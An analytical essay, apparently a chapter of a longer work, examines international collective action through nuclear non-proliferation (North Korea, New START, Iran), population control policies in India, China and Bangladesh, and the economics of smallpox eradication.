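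North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found that it had probably made more plutonium than it admitted. It announced in 1993 that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the decision a day before it took effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium reactor in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power stations. The deal collapsed in 2002, when American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea withdrew from the treaty in January 2003, claiming that it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had served the rest of the notice period ten years earlier. It tested a bomb in 2006, and heavy UN sanctions have not stopped its weapons programme. SIPRI estimates that it now has around 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more.

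The treaty worked partly as intended in North Korea, since inspectors caught the discrepancy more than a decade before the first test. But the other members could not agree on a response that was severe enough to matter and safe enough to carry out. North Korean artillery could devastate Seoul, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse. Miller's argument applies too, because North Korea traded so little with the United States that there was little trade for sanctions to cut off.

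### The end of New START

The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen by more than four-fifths since its peak of about 70,000 in 1986. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, put the total in January 2026 at 12,187. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, available for use, and 4,012 of those were on missiles or at bomber bases.

Treaties explain only part of the fall in nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union and the United States signed treaties in 1987 and 1991 that removed thousands of missiles under inspection. But in 1991 the two presidents also withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through separate announcements, without a treaty or inspections. The Cold War was ending, and neither side had much use for these weapons. The treaties made the cuts they covered easier to verify and harder to reverse.

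New START, signed in 2010, was the last of these agreements. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed each side to carry out 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation over the war in Ukraine, though it said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Russia had offered to respect the limits for another year, and at the NPT conference that spring it was still urging Washington to accept the offer (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

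The global total is still falling, but Kristensen and Korda attribute this entirely to the dismantling of warheads that Russia and the United States had already retired. Their estimate of the stockpile available for use rose by roughly 130 warheads in a year, partly because they revised their figure for Russia. New weapons may soon outnumber the old ones being dismantled. China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country. France announced an increase in its arsenal in March 2026, and Britain has raised the ceiling on its stockpile.

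China's growing arsenal adds a third player to the arms control problem. An arms race between two equals is about the easiest case in the theory of repeated games, because each side can punish the other directly, and Barrett found that such threats can survive renegotiation when there are two players. The United States now wants China to join the negotiations, but China refuses to accept limits alongside countries with several times as many weapons. Even 1,000 Chinese warheads in 2030 would be only a quarter of either the American or the Russian stockpile. A deal without China looks risky to the United States, while a deal that set equal limits for all three would either let China build up or require enormous American and Russian cuts.

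### Three failed review conferences

NPT members meet every five years or so to review the treaty, and they adopt a final document only if nobody objects. The conference of April and May 2026 was the third in a row to end without one. In 2015 the United States blocked the document because of a proposed conference on banning weapons of mass destruction from the Middle East. In 2022 Russia objected to criticism of its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. Flatoff and Kimball report that the main obstacle in 2026 was a single sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it, and also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites.

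The five recognised nuclear powers quarrelled over much else but worked together to weaken the disarmament section. According to the United Nations, the passages they and others had removed from the first draft included language on the urgency of disarmament, criticism of growing arsenals and a call for a successor to New START. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear powers afterwards that it was wrong to assume other countries would keep their side of the treaty while the nuclear powers neglected Article VI.

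All the treaty's legal obligations remain in force when a review conference fails. Earlier conferences failed in 1980, 1990 and 2005, and no rush to acquire nuclear weapons followed, as one would expect if most members stay in the treaty because it restrains their neighbours. Complaints about disarmament matter more when the nuclear powers want something extra from other members, such as stricter inspections or support for sanctions. The next review is due in 2031.

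### Iran and enforcement by force

Iran joined the NPT in 1970. In 2002 an opposition group revealed that it was building secret nuclear plants. Under an agreement with six powers in 2015, Iran limited its uranium enrichment to 3.67 percent and accepted unusually close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, although inspectors had found Iran to be complying, and Iran later began enriching to 60 percent. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of this material, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel started bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined in nine days later.

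On 28 February 2026 the two countries attacked again, in a much wider war, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who had officially forbidden nuclear weapons. In June the United States and Iran signed an interim deal that required Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium and waived American sanctions (Associated Press, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions*, 2026). The deal collapsed within a month (Krauss, *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages*, 2026). In November the United States was carrying out new strikes (Euronews, *US launches new strikes on Iran as Trump claims progress in talks*, 2026) while the two sides kept negotiating.

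There is a serious case that force supports the treaty. An unenforced rule will not deter a government that badly wants the bomb, and sanctions alone may not either, as North Korea shows. Iran had enriched uranium far beyond any ordinary civilian need. The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about, and other governments may now expect the same treatment. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria is not known to have tried again.

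Iraq reacted differently. Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in 1981 delayed work there, but the programme grew elsewhere. Drawing on Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option without a firm plan, and that the raid persuaded Saddam Hussein to start a determined, secret effort.

The attacks on Iran have also left inspectors without most of their knowledge of its nuclear programme. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, the day the bombing began, and still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material. The agency also cannot account for Iran's highly enriched uranium, though it believes much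 of it is in tunnels at Isfahan. Inspectors have not returned to any of the sites bombed in 2025.

Western governments call this "stonewalling", Murphy reported on 19 November in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Iran has an obvious motive to hide its uranium, but its stated worry isn't absurd. In the Dominican Republic Post's *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb* (2026), Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian negotiator, says Iranians fear that inspectors' findings would reach the United States and Israel and help them choose targets. Inspectors may still visit only one plant, the Bushehr power station, which neither country bombed directly.

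Force has therefore probably delayed an Iranian bomb while making it harder to know how long the delay will last. Force is also a very expensive penalty. The Pentagon put the cost of the war at $48.3 billion by November, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz caused a worldwide fuel crisis. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban, by contrast, worked because members gained from applying it and rarely had to. Few states can bomb another country's nuclear plants, and those that can will do it when it suits them, whatever the treaty requires. Nobody has attacked North Korea's plants, but Israel, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT, attacked Iran, a member whose declared sites were under inspection.

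Iranian politicians have noticed the comparison. In September, lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the treaty, the state broadcaster PressTV reported in *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Tserkovny (2026), writing in the Russian magazine *Profil* on 23 November, quoted a member of parliament who claimed that his colleagues had the will to pass it. The government still insists that it will stay. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group told Al Jazeera, whose report the Dominican Republic Post carried, that Iran is keeping one foot inside the treaty and the other near the exit. If Iran did leave, it would have to name the extraordinary events that endanger its supreme interests, and would find this far easier than North Korea did in 2003.

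## Population growth and the attempts to control it

To protect the ozone layer and limit nuclear weapons, governments had to restrain themselves or one another. Population growth depends on couples' choices, and a government that wants fewer births can put pressure on its own citizens. Many governments did so in the 1960s and 1970s, often with money and advice from rich countries, because they feared that population would outgrow the food supply. The world's population has since more than doubled, from about 3.5 billion in 1968 to 8.2 billion in 2024. Yet famine has become rarer, and women have less than half as many children as they did then. Some people therefore cite population growth as a global problem that the world contained by acting together.

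### Births as a commons problem

In a hypothetical village, 100 families share the same land and water. Another child is worth 5 to its parents, who will enjoy its company and rely on its help in old age, but the village as a whole loses 10 because there is less for everyone. The parents bear only a hundredth of that loss, or 0.1, so they come out 4.9 ahead. If every family has another child, each gains 5 but loses 10.

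Hardin applied this reasoning to the whole world in his essay on the commons. He thought that families who had to live on only their own resources would have good reason to limit their size, but that in a welfare state other people share the cost of each child. He also argued that appeals to conscience would be self-defeating. People who responded would have fewer children than people who didn't, so if children take after their parents, each generation would be less responsive than the last. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". He compared it to taxation, which nobody enjoys but people accept because voluntary payment would favour the selfish.

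The argument assumes that parents left to themselves will have more children than is good for the group. European history already gave reason to doubt this. French couples began to have fewer children around 1800, and by the 1930s women in much of Europe were having about two. Their governments had not asked them to, and France had banned the promotion of contraceptives. Children can also benefit strangers, for instance by paying taxes as adults, so the cost to others may be much smaller than 10, or even negative.

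### Ehrlich's famines and the Green Revolution

Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, gave the best-known warning in *The Population Bomb* (1968), which sold more than three million copies. He wrote that the battle to feed humanity was over. Reason's *Civilization Is Doomed, Says Stanford Biologist Paul Ehrlich (Again)* quotes his prediction that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. He wanted the United States to control its own population "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail".

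The world death rate fell instead. According to figures in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026), large famines killed 29.7 million people in the 1960s and 1.1 million in the 2010s, when the population was more than twice as large. This comparison flatters the later decades, because most of the deaths in the 1960s came from a single famine in China, which Mao Zedong's government had caused by forcing farmers into communes and seizing their grain. A longer view also shows a fall, however. Econlib (2014) reports that the historian Cormac Ó Gráda listed six famines with more than a million deaths each in the half-century before Ehrlich's book, and none afterwards. (Some estimates for Bangladesh in 1974 do exceed a million.)

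Ehrlich, who died in March 2026, never accepted that he had been badly wrong. In a letter quoted in Reason's *More Paul Ehrlich Revisionism*, he claimed that at least 200 million people had starved to death since 1968, and cited a UN estimate that hunger and malnutrition killed more than five million children a year. Most of those children died of diseases that a well-fed child would have survived. Their deaths were a terrible failure, but the toll was long-standing and shrinking, whereas Ehrlich had predicted a sudden rise.

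The famines predicted for the 1970s did not come because the food supply grew, above all through the new crop varieties of the Green Revolution. Slower population growth cannot explain their absence. The world had about 4.4 billion people in 1980, and it would have had about 4.5 billion if the population had kept growing by 2 percent a year after 1968.

Traditional wheat grows tall, and if a farmer gives it a lot of fertiliser, the heavy head of grain pulls the stalk over. In Mexico, the American plant breeder Norman Borlaug developed short, sturdy varieties that could use the fertiliser without collapsing, and researchers in the Philippines did the same for rice. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. The world's farmers now get roughly three times as much grain from each hectare as they did in the early 1960s.

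The Green Revolution was an easier kind of collective action than Hardin had in mind. Breeding better seed is close to a single-best-effort good, because a few research stations could do it for everyone. The Rockefeller and Ford foundations paid for much of the early work, although each country still had to provide its own irrigation and fertiliser. *Two Blades of Grass* (2021), by the economists Douglas Gollin, Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Wingender, estimates that a ten-year delay in the Green Revolution would have left incomes per head in developing countries 17 percent lower in 2010. Their population would have been about 220 million larger, since poorer families tend to have more children.

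### From five children per woman to just over two

World population growth peaked at 2.3 percent a year in 1963 and had fallen below 1 percent by 2020, according to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. The main cause is a fall in the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have at the birth rates of a given year. The table uses World Bank estimates from FRED's *Fertility Rate, Total for the World*.

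| Year | Children per woman |
|---|---|
| 1963 | 5.31 |
| 1970 | 4.84 |
| 1980 | 3.73 |
| 1990 | 3.31 |
| 2000 | 2.73 |
| 2010 | 2.57 |
| 2024 | 2.19 |

The figure for 1963 is unusually high because Chinese couples were having the children they had put off during the famine. Even so, half of the fall since then had happened by 1980.

Without migration, a population replaces itself in the long run if women have an average of about 2.1 children. More than half of all countries are now below that level, but the world's population is still growing because past growth has left it with so many young adults. The UN's latest projections, in *World Population Prospects 2024*, show it peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then slowly declining. The UN puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent ten years earlier.

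The peak could come much sooner than the UN projects. The UN assumes that fertility will recover slightly in countries where it is very low, but there is little sign of this so far. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) describes a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick that puts the peak at 2056.

### India's mass sterilisation

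India launched the first national family planning programme in the early 1950s. A study that the World Bank commissioned soon afterwards helped convince India's leaders that rapid population growth was keeping the country poor. From the mid-1960s the central government gave each state a target number of people to sterilise or fit with contraceptive devices, and paid people who agreed.

In June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, jailed her opponents and censored the press. Her son Sanjay, who held no government post, took up sterilisation as a personal cause. At a UN conference in 1974 the health minister, Karan Singh, had called development the best contraceptive. *Getting family planning and population back on track* quotes his 1976 statement that waiting for education and development to lower births was "not a practical solution" and that states could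 make sterilisation compulsory if they wished. Maharashtra passed a law to do so, but it never took effect.

Officials did not need a law to force people to be sterilised. *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* (Pelras and Renk, 2022) describes how the government pressed its own employees to find people to sterilise. Teachers, and in some states tax collectors and police officers, had quotas, often weekly, and could lose their pay or their jobs if they missed them. Poor people were the easiest targets. Many public employees also had to be sterilised themselves to keep their benefits.

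Doctors in India sterilised 2.6 million people in the year to March 1976 and 8.1 million the following year, nearly twice the target, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025). About three-quarters of them were men. Delhi reached almost five times its target and Madhya Pradesh almost four times. A commission set up by the next government received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to the operations and 548 complaints that officials had sterilised unmarried people.

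Gandhi called an election in January 1977 and lost it in March. In *Sterilizations and immunization in India*, Pelras and Renk (2021) quote an opposition slogan that urged voters to "get rid of Indira and save your penis". In a later paper, they found that the states with the most coercion were the most likely to vote out her party. Voters had other reasons to punish the government, which had suspended their freedoms, but few people at the time doubted that sterilisation was one of the main reasons she lost.

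The campaign probably set back efforts to control population growth. The number of sterilisations fell below one million the next year, and the national birth rate dipped slightly, then hardly changed until the mid-1980s. The government renamed the programme "family welfare". *Sterilization regret in India* reports that male sterilisation, the safer and simpler operation, almost disappeared. Of more than four million sterilisations in 2014–15, only about 100,000 were on men.

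Parents also became more reluctant to have their children vaccinated. Pelras and Renk compared children born after the emergency with their older brothers and sisters, in states with different degrees of coercion. They counted as excessive any sterilisations beyond the number that the central government had considered achievable. In a state where half were excessive, children born afterwards were 34 percent less likely to receive the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough than in a state where none were. The researchers think that parents had lost trust in the health services. When polio spread across northern India in 2002, a rumour that the vaccine was meant to sterilise children was still discouraging some parents. This matters beyond India because eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, which no country can enjoy until every country has eliminated the disease.

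Kerala, where sterilisations fell slightly short of the target in 1976–77, became the first large Indian state to reach replacement fertility, in the late 1980s. This shows that a poor Indian state could reach the goal without coercion. It does not prove that coercion was useless elsewhere, because Kerala had better schools and health care than the rest of the country, particularly for women.

### China before and after the one-child policy

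China restricted births for much longer than India. It introduced the one-child policy in 1979–80, but fertility had already fallen from about 5.8 children per woman in 1970 to about 2.8 in 1979. During the 1970s the government ran a campaign called "later, longer, fewer", which told couples to marry later, wait longer between births and have fewer children.

Chinese officials have often said that the one-child policy prevented 400 million births. The estimate projected the slow decline in the birth rate before 1970 forward and compared the result with actual births. It therefore includes births avoided in the 1970s, before the policy existed. It also assumes that the birth rate would have kept falling slowly while tens of millions of people moved to cities, stayed longer at school and became much richer.

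Martin King Whyte, Wang Feng and Yong Cai argued in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015) that the claim was badly wrong. They pointed out that most of the fall in fertility came before the policy, and that economic growth would probably have brought much of the rest. Fertility fell below two children per woman in several other Asian countries without such a limit, including Thailand. However, they also rejected the idea that the 1970s campaign was voluntary. Officials kept records of women's births and contraception, and put heavy pressure on those with unapproved pregnancies to have abortions. The early fall therefore does not prove that development alone would have been enough.

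The American demographer Daniel Goodkind argued in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions* (2017) that the restrictions had a large effect. He complained that critics dismissed the official estimate without offering an alternative. To estimate what would have happened without the restrictions, he used the decline in fertility in other countries. If Chinese fertility had followed Vietnam's from the 1970s, China would have had 360 million more people in 2015. If it had followed the average of 16 countries that critics of the official estimate had chosen, China would have had 520 million more, and Goodkind attributed about 400 million of these to the one-child policy itself. These figures include the missing descendants of people who were never born, so they keep growing long after the restrictions end.

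The reliability of Goodkind's estimates depends on which countries he compares with China. Vietnam had its own two-child policy, which makes the lower figure cautious in one respect. But China in 1970 had unusually good basic schooling and health care for such a poor country, and both tend to reduce fertility. The two sides agree that state pressure mattered in the 1970s. They disagree mainly about how fertility would have changed from 2.8 if the government had then relaxed its restrictions. Fertility might have stayed high or even risen if couples still wanted three or four children, but if the desire for large families was already fading, the one-child policy only sped up the decline.

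China ended the one-child policy in 2016. Births rose to nearly 18 million that year but fell to about 9 million in 2023, even though the government had raised the limit to three children in 2021. By then couples clearly wanted small families, but this is weak evidence about what couples would have wanted in 1980, because those in 2023 had grown up in a society where one child was normal.

The harm done by China's one-child policy is better established than its effect on births. In 1983 alone, doctors carried out more than 20 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions, many of them forced. Because many families wanted a son, some parents aborted or abandoned daughters. In the mid-2000s about 120 boys were born for every 100 girls, compared with a natural ratio of about 105.

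### Home visits in Matlab

A programme in Matlab, a poor farming district in Bangladesh, was much smaller than India's or China's but, unlike them, left an area untouched for comparison. A research centre that studied cholera had been recording every birth and death there since the 1960s, so it could measure small changes in fertility. In October 1977 it divided 149 villages, with about 180,000 people, into two areas of similar size.

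In one area, local women with some secondary schooling visited every married woman at home about once a fortnight. They offered a choice of contraceptives, including pills and injections, and came back to deal with side effects. Later they added vaccinations and other care for mothers and children. The other area had only the ordinary government service, which provided most methods at clinics.

In the first area, the share of married women using contraception rose from under 10 percent to about 30 percent within 18 months. The economists Shareen Joshi and Paul Schultz analysed the long-term results in *Family Planning and Women's and Children's Health* (2013), using village data from 1974, 1982 and 1996. They found that the programme had reduced fertility by about 17 percent, or roughly one child per woman. Fewer children died, and mothers were healthier.

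The centre did not choose the villages at random, so the two areas may have differed in ways that affected the outcome. But fertility had been similar in both before the programme, which makes this some of the best evidence that family planning can reduce births without coercion. The comparison may understate the effect of family planning, since the other villages had a government programme too. Still, the Matlab results explain only part of the fall in fertility across Bangladesh, from nearly seven children per woman to a little over two.

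### Desired family size or government policy

The economist Lant Pritchett argued in *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies* (1994) that family planning programmes had made little difference to fertility. Using surveys from developing countries, he found that the number of children women wanted explained about 90 percent of the difference in fertility between countries. He concluded that women in high-fertility countries mostly had large families because they wanted them, so better access to contraceptives would not change much. He pointed out that the Matlab programme had spent about 35 times as much per woman as a typical Asian programme.

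One objection is that a mother may be unwilling to describe a child she already has as unwanted. Pritchett reached much the same conclusion with measures that avoid this problem, such as whether women wanted another child. A more serious difficulty is that the 90 percent describes differences between countries. Suppose women in one country want six children and have seven, while women in another want two and have three. Desired family size explains the entire difference between the two countries, yet contraceptives could prevent one unwanted birth per woman in each.

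The finding also does not explain why women came to want fewer children. In *Population Control Policies and Fertility Convergence* (2017), Tiloka de Silva and Silvana Tenreyro argue that governments helped to change their minds. By 1976, 40 countries with more than half of the world's people had official policies to reduce fertility. Many of these governments handed out contraceptives and advertised small families as modern and responsible. India's slogan was "we two, our two". De Silva and Tenreyro observe that a woman in 2013 had on average two fewer children than a woman in an equally rich country in 1960, so rising incomes cannot fully explain the decline. They found that fertility fell faster in countries whose programmes had more money or reached more people with their message.

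Other changes could have lowered fertility at a given level of income. Our World in Data's *Global fertility has halved* names women's education and employment, lower child mortality and the rising cost of bringing up children. Norms can also change without a government's help. Brazil never had an official policy to reduce births, but its fertility fell from about six children per woman in 1960 to about 2.3 in 2000. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) found that births declined in areas that began to receive the country's main television network. Most of the leading female characters in the network's soap operas had no children or only one.

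Fertility would therefore probably have fallen a long way without population policies, but more slowly. Matlab shows that an intensive programme can itself reduce fertility meaningfully, and governments may have achieved more by changing people's idea of a normal family. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much population policies reduced fertility worldwide.

### Population as a precedent

Population growth is a poor precedent for climate change because it was not a global collective-action problem. Most of the harm from rapid growth falls on the country where it happens. A government whose population doubles in 25 years has to find the extra schools, farmland and jobs itself, so it has a good reason to act even if no other country does. Hardin's commons existed mainly within countries, which have governments able to tax and regulate.

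Some of the harm from population growth crosses borders. The UN notes that growth tends to increase environmental pressures by adding to demand, though it considers people's behaviour more important than their numbers. The countries with the highest birth rates, such as Niger and Chad, emit very little carbon dioxide per person. Rich countries paid for family planning abroad, an arrangement similar to the Montreal Protocol's fund for developing countries. But many of the recipients already wanted family planning, and no treaty limited births.

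The outcome does well on two of the three tests of success. Famine has stayed far below what Ehrlich expected, and low fertility seems likely to last because couples want small families, so no government has to enforce it. The slowdown in growth also matters a great deal for the future. If the population had kept growing by 2 percent a year since 1968, it would have been about 10.8 billion in 2024 instead of 8.2 billion, and it would exceed 35 billion by the mid-2080s. It is much less clear how much collective action contributed. Much of the slowdown would have happened without it, and the food that prevented famine came mainly from better seeds, fertiliser and irrigation.

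The historian Matthew Connelly argues in *Fatal Misconception* (2008) that population control did great harm for little result. He describes an international movement of foundations, UN agencies and experts who believed they knew the interests of poor people better than poor people did. Many of them had encouraged the use of targets and payments, and some approved of India's sterilisation campaign while it was going on, though none of them ordered it. Robert McNamara, then president of the World Bank, visited India in late 1976 and praised the government's determination. Indian History Collective's *The Emergency Package* likewise traces India's population control to a global project and finds coercion in the programme before 1975.

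The abuses matter first because they harmed people, and a smaller population does not cancel that harm. What Matlab and Kerala achieved without coercion also weakens the claim that it was necessary. The abuses did not meet Hardin's own conditions for coercion either, because the Indians under most pressure had not agreed to it, and they removed the government when they could vote again. Coercion continued even after governments meeting in Cairo in 1994 agreed that couples should decide freely how many children to have. Between 1996 and 2000, Peru forcibly sterilised about 270,000 poor indigenous women, according to Pelras and Renk.

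Many governments now think that their citizens have too few children. *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely* (Weil, 2024) mentions new Chinese policies to support births and a Russian law against "child-free propaganda". The economic argument has reversed. Parents pay most of the cost of raising a child, while everyone who draws a pension shares in the taxes that the child later pays. Governments may find it harder to raise fertility than to lower it. For the 24 countries with fewer than 1.4 children per woman and populations past their peak, the UN estimates a 0.1 percent chance of a return to 2.1 within 30 years.

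## The eradication of smallpox

A country gets most of the benefit of slowing its population growth whatever its neighbours do, but travellers can bring back an infectious disease that it has got rid of. Smallpox, the only human disease ever eradicated, still infected 10 to 15 million people a year in 1967 and killed 1.5 to 2 million of them. The last person to catch it outside a laboratory fell ill in Somalia ten years later.

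### Why one infected country is enough

Eradication is a weakest-link good, so it requires every country to stop the disease from spreading within its borders. Botswana had almost no smallpox until travellers from South Africa started an epidemic there in the early 1970s. Bangladesh stopped transmission in 1970, but refugees brought the virus back after the war of independence. Most industrial countries were free of smallpox by the 1950s, yet they continued to vaccinate their own people and check travellers' vaccination certificates.

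A country doesn't have to vaccinate everyone to eliminate a disease. Let R₀ be the number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune. If a share p of the population is immune, each case infects only R₀ × (1 − p) others. The disease dies out once that number falls below one, so the share that must be immune is

p = 1 − 1/R₀

*Herd immunity* cites an estimate of 70 to 80 percent for smallpox's herd immunity threshold, which corresponds to an R₀ of roughly 3 to 5. If R₀ is 4, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75 percent. At that R₀, each case infects 1.6 people when 60 percent of the population is immune, so ten cases lead to 16 and then to about 26. When 80 percent is immune, each case infects 0.8 people, so ten cases lead to eight and then to about six.

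If people decide for themselves whether to get vaccinated, too few will do so to eliminate smallpox. In *Global Disease Eradication* (2003), Barrett shows that as more people become immune, the risk to an unvaccinated person falls towards zero, while vaccination still takes time and carries a small danger. Some people therefore free-ride on their neighbours' immunity, so eliminating the disease requires a government programme.

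### From the 1959 vote to the last case

The first director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, proposed a global campaign against smallpox in 1953. Member states debated the idea for two years and rejected it as unrealistic. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, raised it again in 1958. His country had ended transmission at home in 1936 but recorded 537 cases between 1950 and 1957 because the virus kept arriving from Afghanistan and Iran. In 1959 WHO's members voted unanimously for eradication.

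The vote committed them to very little. According to *Smallpox and Its Eradication* (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, 1988), WHO estimated that vaccinating the 977 million people in infected areas would cost $97.7 million, but its smallpox budget for 1960 was about $190,000. Until 1967, WHO never had more than one medical officer at headquarters and four or five in the field working specifically on smallpox.

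In 1966 WHO's members agreed to spend $2.4 million a year on an intensified programme and aimed to finish in ten years. Barrett notes that the budget passed by only two votes. Many governments were wary because WHO's campaign to eradicate malaria, which cost more than $2 billion, was failing.

The new programme started in January 1967 under Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist. Seventeen of the 21 countries in its western and central African campaign were free of smallpox within two years. Brazil followed in 1971 and Indonesia in 1972. By late 1973 the virus was endemic only in India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Nepal and Ethiopia. The four Asian countries stopped transmission by the end of 1975. Health workers contained Ethiopia's last outbreak in August 1976, but by then war and refugees had spread the virus to Somalia. Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in the Somali port of Merca, had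 the last naturally occurring case, in October 1977. He recovered and later worked on the campaign against polio.

Some countries had concealed outbreaks, so other governments would not stop vaccinating just because Somalia, or any other country, reported that it was free of smallpox. WHO therefore sent commissions of independent scientists to 63 countries, at least two years after each country's last known infection. Indonesia told its commission that it could go anywhere and look at any record, and most countries followed its example. In May 1980, WHO's members accepted that smallpox had been eradicated.

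Some countries would have eliminated smallpox without a global programme. China, which was not then a member of WHO, did so on its own. Fenner and colleagues think that national campaigns with foreign aid might have cleared the disease from many countries, but probably not from all of them. Because eradication is a weakest-link good, the rest would have had to keep vaccinating if even one country had remained infected.

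### Finding cases instead of vaccinating everyone

The 1959 plan relied on the immunity threshold and called for each infected country to vaccinate 80 percent of its people within four or five years. India had reached that figure by 1973, but it recorded 88,114 cases that year and about 188,000 the next, partly because reporting had improved.

The herd immunity formula assumes that people mix evenly, and in India they did not. In a city where 80 percent of people are immune, vaccinators may have reached only 40 percent of those in one slum. If R₀ is 4, each case there still infects 2.4 others on average. Crowding also raises R₀, and at an R₀ of 6, 83 percent of people would have to be immune to stop the spread.

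Health workers in Africa had already found a better method. In eastern Nigeria in December 1966, the American doctor William Foege had too little vaccine for the whole population. His team asked missionaries by radio where they had seen cases, then vaccinated the people around each case, and the outbreak stopped. Later campaigns made this systematic. Searchers went from house to house with a picture of a child with smallpox and asked whether anyone had seen the disease. When they found a patient, they isolated the patient, vaccinated the household and neighbours, and traced the patient's contacts.

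This method can succeed well below the immunity threshold. If half of a district is immune and R₀ is 4, each case would infect two people on average. If a team protects two-thirds of those people in time, the average falls to about 0.7.

The virus was unusually well suited to this approach. Almost everyone who caught it developed a recognisable rash, and people without symptoms did not pass it on. It spread slowly enough for a team to arrive in time. No animal carried it, and survivors were immune for life. The freeze-dried vaccine withstood tropical heat, and one dose protected people for years. A new two-pronged needle was easy to handle and used less vaccine. Fenner and colleagues considered this combination unique among human infections and warned that the campaign could not serve as a template for others.

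### What eradication cost and saved

The programme cost about $298 million between 1967 and 1979. The infected countries paid about $200 million of that, and *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* quotes Henderson as saying that most spent little more than they had already been spending on control. The other $98 million came from abroad, about a third of it through WHO's regular budget. The United States was the largest donor, with $25 million, followed by Sweden with $15.7 million and the Soviet Union with $8.8 million.

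Fenner and colleagues estimate that smallpox had been costing the world at least $1.35 billion a year. About $1 billion of this was the lost output of people who died in poor countries. Smallpox cost the United States $150 million in 1968, even though the disease no longer occurred there. Most of that went toward vaccinating 14 million people. Nine of those vaccinated died from complications.

The figure for poor countries is uncertain. Fenner and colleagues extrapolated it from a study that put India's lost output at $700 million a year, whereas another study put India's total benefit from eradication at $150 million. But eradication would have been well worth the money even if poor countries had gained nothing, because rich countries saved roughly $350 million a year, more than the whole programme cost over its 13 years. Miller, Barrett and Henderson (2006), in *Control and Eradication*,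 count the savings in all countries, discount future ones at 3 percent a year, and estimate $159 of benefit for every dollar spent.

### Why rich countries gained by paying, and paid so little

In *Eradication versus control* (2004), Barrett asks when countries would eradicate a disease without anyone forcing them. They need no agreement if each country gains by eliminating the disease whatever the others do. If each gains only when all the others eliminate it too, they need assurance that everyone will take part. But the last infected country may lose by eliminating the disease, because it pays the full cost of doing so and gets only a fraction of the world's benefit.

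Suppose eradication is worth 20 to each of ten states, but the last infected state would have to spend 25 to eliminate the disease. Without help, it would refuse, and the other nine would miss out on a total of 180. If those nine paid 6 of the 25, the last state would gain 1 and they would still gain a total of 174.

India was not in that position, because on the lower estimate it stood to gain $150 million a year, while its campaign cost about $17 million a year. It decided on a programme a month after the 1959 vote but lacked the organisation and expertise to make it work. Ethiopia was closer to being the reluctant last country. *Towards the endgame and beyond* points out that famine was a much bigger problem there than smallpox, which by then circulated in a mild form.

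Rich countries had a selfish reason to help both, because eradicating smallpox would let them stop vaccinating at home. A country that has eliminated measles gains little by paying for measles control abroad, because it must keep vaccinating its own people. Again using a discount rate of 3 percent, Barrett values the American saving from smallpox eradication at about $5 billion, fifty times the entire international bill. The United States would have gained far more than it spent even if it had paid that bill alone. In Olson's terms, it was the member with a large enough stake to provide the good by itself.

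Yet the programme was almost always short of money. In its first seven years, cash donations totalled less than $200,000 a year. In February 1976, when Ethiopia had the only known cases, Henderson wrote that "we simply don't have the money" to continue there beyond April or May. Fenner and colleagues report that staff had to make personal and often repeated appeals for every contribution.

Barrett suggests two reasons. The United States may have held back because it hoped that others would contribute and thought it fair that they should. The second reason is that although nobody opposed eradication, the savings were spread so thinly within each country that nobody lobbied hard for it. The failure to eradicate malaria also made donors doubt that smallpox could be eradicated, which is why UNICEF, the UN children's fund, stopped contributing after 1972. But with a return of fifty to one, the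 United States should have been willing to pay the whole bill even if it had thought the chance of success was only one in ten.

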